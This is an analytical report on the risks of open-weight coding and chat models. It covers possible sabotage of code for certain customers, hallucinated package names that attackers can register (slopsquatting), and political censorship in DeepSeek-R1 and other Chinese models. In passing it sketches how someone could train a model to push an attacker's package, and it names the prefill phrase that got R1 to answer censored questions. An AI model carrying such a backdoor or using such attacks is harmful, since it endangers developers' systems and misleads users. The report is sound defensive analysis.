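Hirundo's test was in a better position than this example because it found a larger absolute gap. Detecting a change from 59% to 70% with the same reliability takes about 295 applications per customer. Hirundo used 190, which gave it roughly a 60% chance of detecting a change that large. A test of that size also tends to exaggerate the gaps it finds, because a gap must be nearly 10 points to count as significant. A true gap of 5 points would either go undetected or appear about twice as large.

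### Earlier tests of Chinese models

Hirundo was following up on earlier work, so its result is less likely to be a fluke. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the US government contractor Booz Allen, tested four Chinese models and one American model in May. Booz Allen reported that Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when the prompt said the code was for a US federal agency. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%. Kimi K2.5's score didn't change, and the score of the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by 18%.

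The 130% is not comparable with Hirundo's 19%, because Booz Allen scored the flaws in the code, while Hirundo measured the share of applications that an attacker could break into. A share of 59% can't rise by 130%. The 130% figure is also less certain than it looks. According to the technical appendix, Booz Allen carried out 3,389 runs but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, because the models refused so many requests. That averages less than one scored run for each combination of five models, eight tasks and 27 customer descriptions, although Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times. Its main report gives no significance test or margin of error for the changes.

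Hirundo's phrases for the US defence contractor, the Hong Kong group and the football fans all appear in Booz Allen's list. Reusing them was a fair way to check an earlier result, but a quirk of those phrases might have affected both studies' results.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* described a similar effect in DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. According to Luria's summary, the model wrote vulnerable code in 27.2% of cases when the request mentioned Tibet and in 19% when it didn't.

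Antipov reports that an independent check has cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions. A larger repeat, with the comparisons fixed beforehand and several wordings for each customer, would show whether code quality differs between customers.

### Why the customer might matter

If the gap is real, deliberate sabotage is the explanation with the least evidence. Luria describes the earlier findings as "early evidence of backdoors", but Booz Allen says it has no proof of intent. The effect is also much weaker than the one planted in *Sleeper Agents*, and most of the US contractor's applications would have been hackable without any trigger. An attacker who wanted to harm US contractors would presumably not also leave 59% of Chinese contractors' applications hackable. But a small effect is easier to deny, so the size of the gap can't rule out intent. Training records could settle the matter, for example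 if they contained examples pairing American customers with flawed code.

Alternatively, the model may have learned unintended associations from its training data. Phrases about American contractors and phrases about Chinese ones may appear near different kinds of code, such as older tutorials or more complicated systems. The model might then write longer, and so riskier, programs for one customer. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found evidence that Chinese state-controlled media gets into training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. That evidence is about prose, so applying it to a missing check in a web application is a guess.

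Testers could check this explanation without Alibaba's help. They could compare the length and design of the code for each customer, and test pairs of customers with no political meaning for China, such as a Brazilian and a Portuguese bakery. If code quality also differed within those pairs, politics would be an unlikely cause. Claude's result is some evidence against a purely general association between US government work and bad code, but it comes from one model.

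The gap could also be a side effect of political training. Chinese developers train their models to avoid certain subjects, and a model that has learned to be reluctant about Hong Kong's democracy movement might be less thorough when it writes software for that movement. Booz Allen gives a possible example of such reluctance. When MiniMax M2.5 was asked for missile-related code, it referred to a rule against military assistance in its written reasoning, then wrote the code anyway, with more bugs than usual. That rule was about weapons in general, though, and Hirundo's comparison of two defence contractors should largely cancel out any reluctance about military work.

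This explanation fits the Hong Kong result better than the American one, since a US contractor's website is not an obviously forbidden subject. Booz Allen also found that Kimi K2.5 refused political requests about as often as the other Chinese models, yet its code was no worse for the US agency, so political training doesn't always affect code. The most direct test would be to run the same requests on copies of Qwen3-Coder saved before and after its political training, which Alibaba could do if it kept them.

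The gap in code quality seems most likely to come from a mixture of unintended bias and chance, and the true gap is probably smaller than the reported one. The data can't yet separate the effects of learned associations from the side effects of political training.

### What the modified model adds

Hirundo's modification is its main evidence for the political explanation. The company changed the model's weights to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. On its own test of 500 politically sensitive questions, the share of censored or slanted answers fell from 46.6% to 4%. According to Antipov, Hirundo says it used no programming tasks and none of the experiment's customer descriptions to make the change. All three gaps nevertheless closed or slightly reversed. There is no obvious reason for a purely political change to affect code unless the two are connected.

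These results are uncertain, however, because both the 11-point gap and the 1-point gap that replaced it have wide margins of error. If the modification had no effect on the gap between the contractors, a change this large would occur roughly 15% of the time, and the same is true of the test that asked for secure code. Chance is an unlikely explanation only for the Hong Kong leaks, where that figure is about 2%. If the original gaps were partly luck, even the unmodified model would probably show smaller gaps in a new batch of applications.

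The modification also seems to have improved the code for neutral customers. Their leak rate fell from 37% to 30%, and when the prompt asked for secure code, the share of hackable applications fell from 59% to 48%. Each drop could just about be chance, but together they suggest that Hirundo changed how the model writes code in general. If the problem were only political attitudes, the applications for neutral customers should have stayed about the same.

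As a control, Hirundo could alter a second copy of the model to the same degree on an unrelated subject, such as its opinions about food, and rerun the coding test. If the gaps closed in that copy too, the political content of the original change would not explain why they closed in the first.

Luria says the experiment proves that the vulnerability is in the weights. Hirundo changed only the customer's description, so a real gap would have to come from how the weights respond to that description. But a planted backdoor, a learned association or a side effect of training could each cause such a gap, and the experiment doesn't show which is responsible. Hirundo has published the modified model for download, so anyone can investigate further. Hirundo also reports that on ten other coding tasks, the modified model built working applications as often as the original did.

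Someone who uses the original model offline can easily avoid the possible effect by leaving the customer out of the prompt. This is harder with an agent, because the project's files may name the customer anyway. The two-user test described earlier is more useful because it catches the main flaw whoever the customer is.

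## The react-codeshift package: installing software that a model invented

So far, the flaws have been in code that a model wrote itself. But most programs also use packages, which are reusable code that other people wrote, and a coding model helps choose them. An installer downloads packages from a package registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Sometimes a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, which researchers call package hallucination.

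By January 2026, 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions to run an npm package called react-codeshift, as Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. Nobody had published a package with that name. Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered it on 14 January so that an attacker couldn't.

### How one mistake reached 237 repositories

The name looks like a blend of two real packages. The first, jscodeshift, rewrites JavaScript code automatically, and the second, react-codemod, does this for programs that use React, a library for building web pages. Eriksen traced the name to an October 2025 commit that added 47 AI-written "skills", text files that tell a coding agent how to do particular tasks. At least two of them included the command `npx react-codeshift`. If a package isn't already on the computer, npx offers to download it from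 npm and run it immediately.

Almost all of the 237 repositories were copies of the original. One user had put the file into more than 30 of their own projects, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. The figure therefore shows how far a single mistake can spread by copying, not how often models make it.

Eriksen published an empty package under the name and tracked its downloads. It got about 74 on the first day, which is normal because automatic scanners fetch every new package. Such downloads usually stop after that, but react-codeshift got one to four a day for the next five days. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the instructions. That is plausible, although download counts don't identify who or what made each request.

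### Researchers' tests and real attacks

An earlier test drew far more downloads. Security researcher Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noted which invented packages came up repeatedly, according to Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. One was huggingface-cli. The real tool is part of the huggingface_hub package, so the correct command is `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. In early 2024 Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name, and people downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months. Durnas adds in *What is Slopsquatting?* that Alibaba had copied the wrong command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

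Both packages were harmless because researchers had registered them. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that models tend to invent, so that people install the attacker's code. The developer Nesbitt traces the word to a conversation with Seth Larson in April 2025.

Confirmed attacks are harder to find. Durnas describes a malicious npm package called unused-imports, whose name shortens that of the real eslint-plugin-unused-imports. A model could easily recommend the short name, but a person could also misremember the full one, and Durnas acknowledges that nobody can prove why the attacker chose it.

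In August 2026, someone published hundreds of malicious packages on npm within about 48 hours. The text of OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* is less certain than its title, and says only that the names appear to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes names that combine terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" with other words. One name resembles `dolyame-boxy-desktop-bnpl-card-gallery`, which a model seems unlikely to recommend to many people. Neither report offers evidence that a model ever suggested any of the names, so the campaign shouldn't count as a confirmed case of slopsquatting. Someone could check by asking several models thousands of coding questions and looking for the names in the answers.

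Many of the packages had version numbers beginning with 35, which would fit a different attack called dependency confusion. As Nesbitt explains, the attacker gives a public package the same name as a company's private one and a much higher version number, so a badly configured installer picks the public package. The August names may have been guesses at the names of private packages, but this is speculation.

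### Why models invent names and repeat them

A model writes a package name one token at a time, like any other text. After `npx react-code`, both "mod" and "shift" are likely continuations, because each follows "code" in the name of a real tool. The model does this without checking whether the resulting package exists. In *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Park found that models joined familiar fragments in this way mainly when a task called for several new or obscure libraries. Models can also reproduce a real name but attach it to the wrong language. Durnas reports that 8.7% of invented Python package names belonged to real JavaScript packages.

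Some wrong names probably come from the training data. Tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name or by the name of a command it provides. For example, the huggingface_hub package provided a command called `huggingface-cli`, so the invented package name already appeared in text that models were trained on. The copies of react-codeshift on GitHub could likewise lead future models to suggest that name.

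An attacker needs to predict which invented names will come up again. The main evidence is from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which studied 16 models and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented packages and ran each one ten more times. IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) reports that 43% of the invented names came back every time. *Package Hallucinations* (2025), a later summary by Spracklen and colleagues, reports that about 60% came back at least once.

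For the prompts where the same invented name always came back, the model must have been very likely to produce that name, rather than drawing it by bad luck. Even a name with a 93% chance of appearing in each answer has only about an even chance of appearing in ten answers in a row. Lowering the temperature would make these names even more likely.

An attacker can therefore ask a model common questions, collect the packages it recommends, and register the ones that don't exist. With an open-weight model, the attacker can run the same weights as the victims. Registration is free, and neither npm nor PyPI reviews a new user's first upload. Before the attacker registers a package, a developer who tries to install it gets an error and loses a few minutes. Afterwards, the installation succeeds, and the attacker's code can run with the developer's permissions.

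### Why an offline model can cause this

Park asked OpenAI's Deep Research agent to build a web application. When the application crashed, the agent recommended installing starlette-reverse-proxy, a Python package that didn't exist. An offline model could give the same advice. The developer would then run `pip install starlette-reverse-proxy` on a connected computer, and the installer, pip, would contact PyPI. The model has no part in that connection, so blocking its network access doesn't prevent the download.

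If the developer's computer is offline too, the installation fails and does no harm yet. But the error doesn't suggest that the name is wrong, as it would on a connected computer, because every new package fails to install offline. The developer, or an agent, may then leave the name in the project's list of required packages. A colleague's computer or an automatic build server can install the package later, and nobody there will know that a model chose it.

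Agents shorten this process if they have permission to run installers. They can also look package names up online, which an offline agent can't do. In Park's tests, coding agents invented roughly half as many packages as plain models did, and an agent with live documentation and web search invented even fewer.

### The 2024 measurement and its units

Spracklen and colleagues used language models to generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. They found that 19.7% of the packages the models recommended didn't exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

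These percentages are shares of packages, but some accounts present them as shares of programs. The University of Texas at San Antonio, where several of the researchers worked, says on its website (UTSA) that 440,445 of 2.23 million "code samples" referred to invented packages. The study had only 576,000 samples, so the 2.23 million must be packages. Socket, a security company, reports the overall figure correctly but writes that the worst models hallucinated in over a third of "outputs".

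The difference matters because one program can use several packages. If 19.7% of packages are invented and a program needs four, the chance that at least one is invented is

$$1 - (1 - 0.197)^4 \approx 58\%$$

This assumes that the errors are independent. If they all fell in the same few programs, the share of programs with an error could be as low as about 20%.

The researchers searched each answer for install commands, then asked the model which packages the code needed and which others might help with the task. They counted the packages from all three sources, so a developer who never asks for further suggestions may see fewer invented names than the researchers did.

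### The 2026 repeat

In April 2026 an independent researcher put the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The results are in Churilov (2026), *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, which gives rates for both packages and whole answers:

| Model | Share of packages that were invented | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
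| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The rates for answers are lower because many answers mention no package. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, refused or gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

These figures replace the ones in earlier versions of the paper, which still circulate. Those versions gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and listed 127 names as invented by all five models. PyPI's security team and Socket reviewed the list and found that outsiders could still register 53 of the names. In November, Churilov checked every name against the live registries and found that many weren't invented. Some belonged to packages newer than the lists used before. Others came from correct code, because a Python program may load a package under a different name from the one used to install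 it. The image package Pillow, for example, loads with `import PIL`.

The corrected list has 104 names that all five models invented. Outsiders appear to be able to register 12 of the 16 npm names on it, but Churilov has no new estimate of how many of the 88 PyPI names are available. An attacker who registers one of these names could reach users of all five models.

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, did about as well as the closed ones, so the large gap between the two groups in 2024 has disappeared among leading models. All five rates are close to those of the commercial models in 2024, which suggests that the best models have improved little. The true rates could be somewhat higher, since the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the newer models may have trained on them.

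Churilov also found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, within about six months. One of the 25 resulting packages contained malware, and npm removed it. This is the closest case to a confirmed attack, but there is no evidence that the attacker got the name from a model or that anyone installed the package on a model's advice. Some of the other registrations may have been defensive, like Eriksen's.

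The list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months. Published names were no more likely to be registered than unpublished ones, but the comparison was small and could reliably have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

### Small models that people run at home

Small models do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight models with about 1 to 8 billion weights to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks in four programming languages. Invented packages made up 16.1% of the recommendations from the best model, Mistral 7B, and 47.9% of those from the worst, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights.

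Within each family, larger models invented a smaller share of their packages. Gemma 3's rate fell from 38.2% with 1 billion weights to 18.4% with 4 billion. The rate also varied with the programming language. Mistral 7B invented 7.6% of its JavaScript packages, while the small Qwen model invented 63.1% of its packages for Rust, a less widely used language.

These rates aren't directly comparable with Churilov's, because Djire and colleagues asked for lists of packages instead of programs, and a model can pad a list with doubtful suggestions. The small Qwen model's rate drops from 47.9% to 30% when averaged over prompts, because its longest lists contained a larger share of invented names. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so a newer and larger one, like the 27-billion-weight Qwen that Willison runs on a laptop, may do considerably better.

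Djire and colleagues argue that earlier studies exaggerated the problem by counting modules that come with a language, such as Python's `math`, as invented packages. Without a correction for this, their own average for Python would have been 32.3% instead of 24.7%. Churilov found no such errors in the 2026 data, so it is unclear how much they affected the 2024 results.

Compressed models make the same kind of mistake. In the Go language, a package's name is usually a web address. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that a model with 1.5 billion weights, each stored in four bits, invented more than half of the GitHub addresses it gave for packages.

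The risk also depends on the type of request. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B two attempts at each of 300 Python tasks and checked the packages in its code. The model failed this check both times on up to 10% of routine tasks, but on 40% to 73% of tasks designed to make it invent a package. Someone who asks a small model for ordinary scripts with well-known packages is therefore at much less risk than someone who asks for "the newest library" for an unusual job.

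### Packages that exist but are harmful

A model can also recommend a malicious package that already exists. Security researchers found 245,000 malicious packages in public registries in 2023, according to Spracklen and colleagues. The five models in Churilov's study suggested at least 23 package names that had once hosted malware. The registries had already removed the malware, so the install commands were no longer dangerous.

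Raj and Sahu report a more alarming result, that half of the 179 flags their software raised for suspicious package names were for names already on PyPI. The software often flagged the same name several times. They describe the packages on PyPI as squats or low-quality lookalikes of real projects. However, the software judged packages by details such as how many maintainers they listed, and nobody showed that the packages contained malware. More than half of the flags for names on PyPI were for names like `pil` (36 flags), `faiss` and `skimage`, which correct Python code uses to load well-known packages. The model's code may therefore have been right, though a developer could still get into trouble by trying to install `pil` instead of Pillow.

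Outdated versions of real packages are a third danger, and probably a common one. A model learns version numbers from its training data, and an offline model can't find out about flaws discovered after its training. Park warns that real packages may contain unpatched flaws but doesn't measure how often agents choose such packages. In Andročec's experiment, described earlier, scanners found packages with known serious flaws in the agents' applications. The experiment didn't test offline models, so how often they choose flawed packages remains unknown.

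### A model trained to recommend one package

Spracklen and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the model and has to exploit mistakes it already makes, but someone who can alter an open-weight model doesn't have to rely on those mistakes.

Suppose an attacker publishes a working package that reads dates from text, then trains a copy of a popular coding model to recommend it whenever a program handles dates. The attacker uploads the copy to a model hub. Because the package exists from the beginning, users get no error message when they install it, and checking the registry reveals nothing wrong. The package may be harmless for months, until the attacker releases a malicious update. Like BadSeek's script, it gives the attacker a way to change the attack and some feedback, in this case through its download count.

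The measurement studies would miss this because they count only packages that don't exist. Comparing several models might reveal it, if one recommends an obscure package far more often than the others. The difference could also be an accidental result of training, so a reviewer would still have to examine the package.

### Which defences would work

Checking that a package exists catches an invented name only until an attacker registers it. An offline user can make this check more useful with a saved list of package names. PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so a plain list of both would take up roughly 100 megabytes. An old list is safer in one respect, because it doesn't include names that attackers have registered since it was saved.

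Developers can also give the model entries from the registry with each request. When Djire and colleagues did this, the average rate of invented packages fell from 24.7% to 11.5% for Python, but for JavaScript it rose in seven of the eight models. The entries could also include a malicious package.

Asking a second model is a weak check if it is related to the first. When Llama 3.1 8B failed a task twice, Raj and Sahu passed it to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, which also failed about 84% of the time.

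Stronger defences control what the installer can download. Suppose an attacker had registered react-codeshift in October 2025, when the skill files appeared, and an agent had tried to run it the following January.

An approved-package list would have blocked react-codeshift, provided the agent couldn't bypass the list. The installer accepts only packages that somebody has reviewed, whatever their age or popularity. Reviewers can be fooled, though. Spracklen and colleagues point out that attackers can write convincing documentation and set up a fake project page. Durnas recommends checking who published a package and when, which is harder to fake than a description. The list must also cover the packages that each approved package installs.

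A private mirror is a company's own copy of a registry. Some mirrors fetch whatever a user requests, so they would have delivered the malicious package as readily as npm. A mirror that holds only reviewed packages works like an approved list, and developers can install from it without an internet connection.

A version lock records the exact version of each package in a project, usually with a hash of its contents. It protects a project that already uses a safe version from a malicious update, but it doesn't check whether a new package is safe. If a developer had added react-codeshift to a project, the lock would have recorded the attacker's file, and every colleague would have received an identical copy. A lock also keeps an outdated version in place until somebody changes it.

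Some installers can refuse anything published within, say, the past two weeks. This gives security companies time to find malware, and it would probably have stopped most of the August packages, since researchers reported the campaign within days. It wouldn't have stopped react-codeshift, which would have been three months old by January. A slopsquatter can wait out the delay because the models keep recommending the same name. The delay also holds back security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them.

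Blocking the scripts that packages run during installation is also not enough, because the August malware started when a program loaded the package.

A developer can find outdated versions with known flaws by checking the project's locked versions against a database. OSV, the public database that Churilov used to identify malicious packages, also lists flaws in legitimate ones. Developers can download it for offline checks, but they have to keep updating their copy to include newly found flaws.

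## DeepSeek-R1 run locally: slanted answers and advice

Someone who runs DeepSeek-R1 offline avoids the DeepSeek app's data collection but still gets the model's one-sided answers about Chinese politics. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked R1 about the history of Taiwan's independence movement. R1 answered that Taiwan has always belonged to China and that reunification will surely come, without explaining how the movement arose.

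### How often R1 censors its answers

The researchers first had to separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals, such as declining to explain how to make a weapon. They chose 96 topics with the help of an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, and gathered questions about them, mostly from Reddit and Twitter. They dropped every question that any of three American models (o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B) flagged as unsafe. They then asked R1 the remaining questions and kept the 10,030 that it censored.

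An answer counted as censored if R1 skipped its usual step-by-step reasoning and then either refused or gave a stock statement favourable to China. Of the censored answers, 2.7% were refusals and 97.3% were favourable statements, which are harder to recognise as censorship because the user does get an answer.

The researchers selected the 10,030 questions because R1 censored them, so those questions can't show how often it censors. To measure the rate, Naseh and colleagues had another model write 30 new questions on each topic. R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the 96 topics, and more than 90% on 86 of the 96. The lowest rate, for Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, was two thirds. But Chinese censors care about all these topics, so the rates don't apply to everything a user might ask about China.

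The researchers also translated the original 10,030 questions. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. The rate in English is 100% only because the researchers picked questions that R1 had censored in English.

### Evidence that the slant is in the weights

A hosted chatbot can censor answers through its weights or through a separate filter on the company's server. Only censorship in the weights affects offline users. Naseh and colleagues describe R1's censorship as built into the version distributed for local use, although their main text doesn't specify where they ran R1.

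Their method for getting around the censorship supports this. They started R1's reasoning for it with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary, and R1 then fully answered 97.86% of the censored questions. A server filter that blocked certain topics would probably have blocked these answers too. It is more likely that the weights contain the information but make the stock statement a much more probable continuation. Once the text contains the start of R1's reasoning, other continuations become more probable.

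By contrast, Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when run locally, but it was much stricter on Alibaba's website. Offline users avoid that kind of censorship because it is applied on the server.

Many people who think they run R1 at home are running a different model. The full R1 has 671 billion weights, far too many for a laptop. DeepSeek also released six smaller "distilled" models, which it made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. None of the six distilled models censored more than 0.3% of the questions, while DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, censored about 13%.

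These low rates don't prove that the smaller models are neutral, because the researchers were looking for refusals and stock statements. A full, well-written answer that left out the main criticism would have passed. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues looked for this subtler slant in models from ten companies, some of which had built theirs on Chinese models. They found some in models from all ten. The study, funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, was qualitative, so it doesn't establish how common the slant is.

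Naseh and colleagues also tested how much training it takes to add censorship. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and the censorship spread to other Chinese political topics. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a user who chose the model for those scores would have had no warning of the censorship.

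### Why Chinese developers train models this way

Chinese developers have a legal reason to do this. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, explain that rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before release. According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, a company must submit 2,000 test questions, and its model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by staying within official limits.

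Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, was released before the rules took effect. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but Pan and Xu warn that their comparison can't prove it, and ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain the difference.

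R1's slant therefore falls between the learned bias and the planting described at the start. DeepSeek apparently rewarded certain answers on purpose, but the requirement is public and the slant is easy to find.

### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones. In September 2025, it reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models did.

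The underlying rates are lower than that comparison may suggest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 followed misleading CCP talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% of answers from the American models. The article also notes that the weights run locally, which is further evidence that the slant doesn't come from DeepSeek's servers.

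In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These figures aren't comparable with those for V3.1 because CAISI had expanded its set of questions.

CAISI's 2026 evaluations don't include results for state narratives. In April, CAISI measured the abilities and costs of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers abilities, security and safeguards. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only Kimi K3's hacking skills.

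CAISI has a political interest in the outcome. Its 2025 announcement quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and independent researchers have found the same general pattern. But CAISI's test counts only Chinese narratives, so it can't reveal an American slant in American models.

### Tests that include Western models

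*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) is the most recent broad comparison, published by Vals AI, a company that tests models. Ozerov asked more than 20 models from several countries hundreds of questions in five languages and scored how far each answer favoured the Chinese government. R1's answers were the most favourable. But GLM-5.3 Flash, another Chinese model, plainly answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and some Western models occasionally repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

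Ozerov found that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse political questions and often endorse official positions instead, so counting refusals would miss these endorsements. Chinese models were less favourable to China when Ozerov asked in English, told them they were working for an American company, or ran them in a coding harness such as Pi. Forcing models to answer yes or no sometimes changed the results a lot, so a single score is only a rough guide to what a user will see.

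American models' answers also depend on the language of the question. *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that researchers in the *Nature* study mentioned earlier asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus. If language made no difference, these figures would be about 50%.

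The *Nature* researchers also showed that training data can cause such a slant without anyone writing a rule about which answers to give. They took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained it further on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. Nearly 80% of the time, its answers were then more favourable to Beijing than the original model's. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

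Western companies' models can also refuse to criticise foreign governments. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, asked ten models to write political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. The open-weight Llama 4 Maverick wrote every protest flyer requested about Donald Trump and King Charles, but none of the five about Xi Jinping.

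A model's origin still affects how it responds. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026) found that models' ratings of political figures vary with the region where the model was made, in the West as well as in China. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested requests that differed only in the country. Chinese models refused more often when the activity was in China than when it was in a foreign or fictional place, and the gap also appeared among open-weight models.

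*InfoOps Bench* (2026) found large differences between models. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless political claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. For ten of the 19 models, the drop was less than 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the requests critical of China than with the harmless ones. However, *InfoOps Bench* attributes some of the blocking to the companies that host the models, so an offline copy might behave differently.

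### Whether the slant reaches other kinds of advice

Most people install an offline model for reasons other than asking about Tiananmen Square, so the wider risk depends on whether similar slants affect its advice about health, law, security or what to buy.

CEIAS tested how far the political slant spreads by asking four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 replaced about one answer in three with official Chinese statements, and DeepSeek V3.2 about one in four. For example, Kimi's answer to a question about how Australia views the international order soon turned to the leadership of the Communist Party of China. The topic affected the answers much more than the country's relations with China did.

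Answers about food, geography, education, and most economic and technological topics were normal, except when they involved Taiwan. Even a question about Taiwanese cuisine could produce a statement that Taiwan belongs to China. CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts. Some hosts may add their own instructions, so the results may differ from those of a local copy. CEIAS asked each question only once and used another model to score the answers.

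In medicine, the evidence is only about policy. In *DeepSeek for healthcare*, Anibal, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp whether China's zero-COVID policy had violated civil liberties. The model praised the policy and the Party. When they asked the equivalent question about the United States, it gave arguments on both sides and described several court rulings. A health official who asked it to compare the two countries' policies could be badly misled. But this small case study doesn't show that the model would recommend the wrong drug to a patient.

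The closest evidence on legal advice comes from the Oversight Board's test. Nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's refusals to write flyers about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. The testers were in Australia, where those laws don't normally apply. A user who took such a refusal as legal guidance would think the law forbids more than it does. This mistake involves only one type of law and doesn't show that advice on contracts or taxes is slanted.

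*Hawkish AI?*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that DeepSeek-V3 tends to recommend escalation in foreign policy questions. This could affect real advice if an official relied on the model, but recommending escalation doesn't obviously serve China, and the model may have picked up the tendency by accident. The link between politics and code quality in Qwen3-Coder is also uncertain.

None of these tests provides direct evidence about advice on purchases. CEIAS asked about countries' economies, not which of two products to buy. Someone could presumably train a model to favour a brand, as in the earlier example of the date-reading package, but political tests can't show whether anyone has done this in a popular open-weight model.

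Political slant can still get into ordinary work. Ozerov gave models routine tasks that touched on politics only indirectly, and some inserted official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's latest image model did this too. A company that published such a document unchecked could offend customers or appear to take a political position.

### Whether biased assistance changes people's views

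A slanted answer causes harm only if it affects what somebody thinks or does. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested for such an effect in an online experiment where 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some participants had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

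Afterwards, the participants answered a survey about their own views, and 500 other people judged the opinions in their posts. The assistant's opinion affected both the posts and the survey answers. The effect on the survey answers is more worrying because it suggests that some participants changed their minds. In the posts, they might have accepted suggested sentences to save time without believing them.

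The experiment is strong evidence that the assistant changed participants' opinions, since the researchers chose which opinion it promoted. It is weaker evidence about the harm from an offline model in 2026. The participants had little at stake and wrote about one broad question, on which many people may not have firm views. They took the survey after the writing task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change would last for months. The researchers also made the assistant argue for one side, while a learned bias may appear in only some answers.

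Buying something is different again, because people may compare prices or ask a colleague first. They may also trust a model more on a technical product than on a social question they have discussed for years. A good test would have people choose real products with help from either a neutral or a slanted assistant, then check whether they noticed the slant and whether they regretted the choice a month later.

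### False statements, omissions and rankings

Slanted advice is easiest to catch when it takes the form of a false statement, because the user can look it up. In Pan and Xu's study, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. A user could find this error with any encyclopedia, but an offline user would need a saved copy and a reason to open it.

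An omission is harder to catch, because every sentence may be true and a reader who has never heard of the missing fact won't know to look for it. One model's answer to a question about internet censorship in China was that the government manages the internet according to law. The answer didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.

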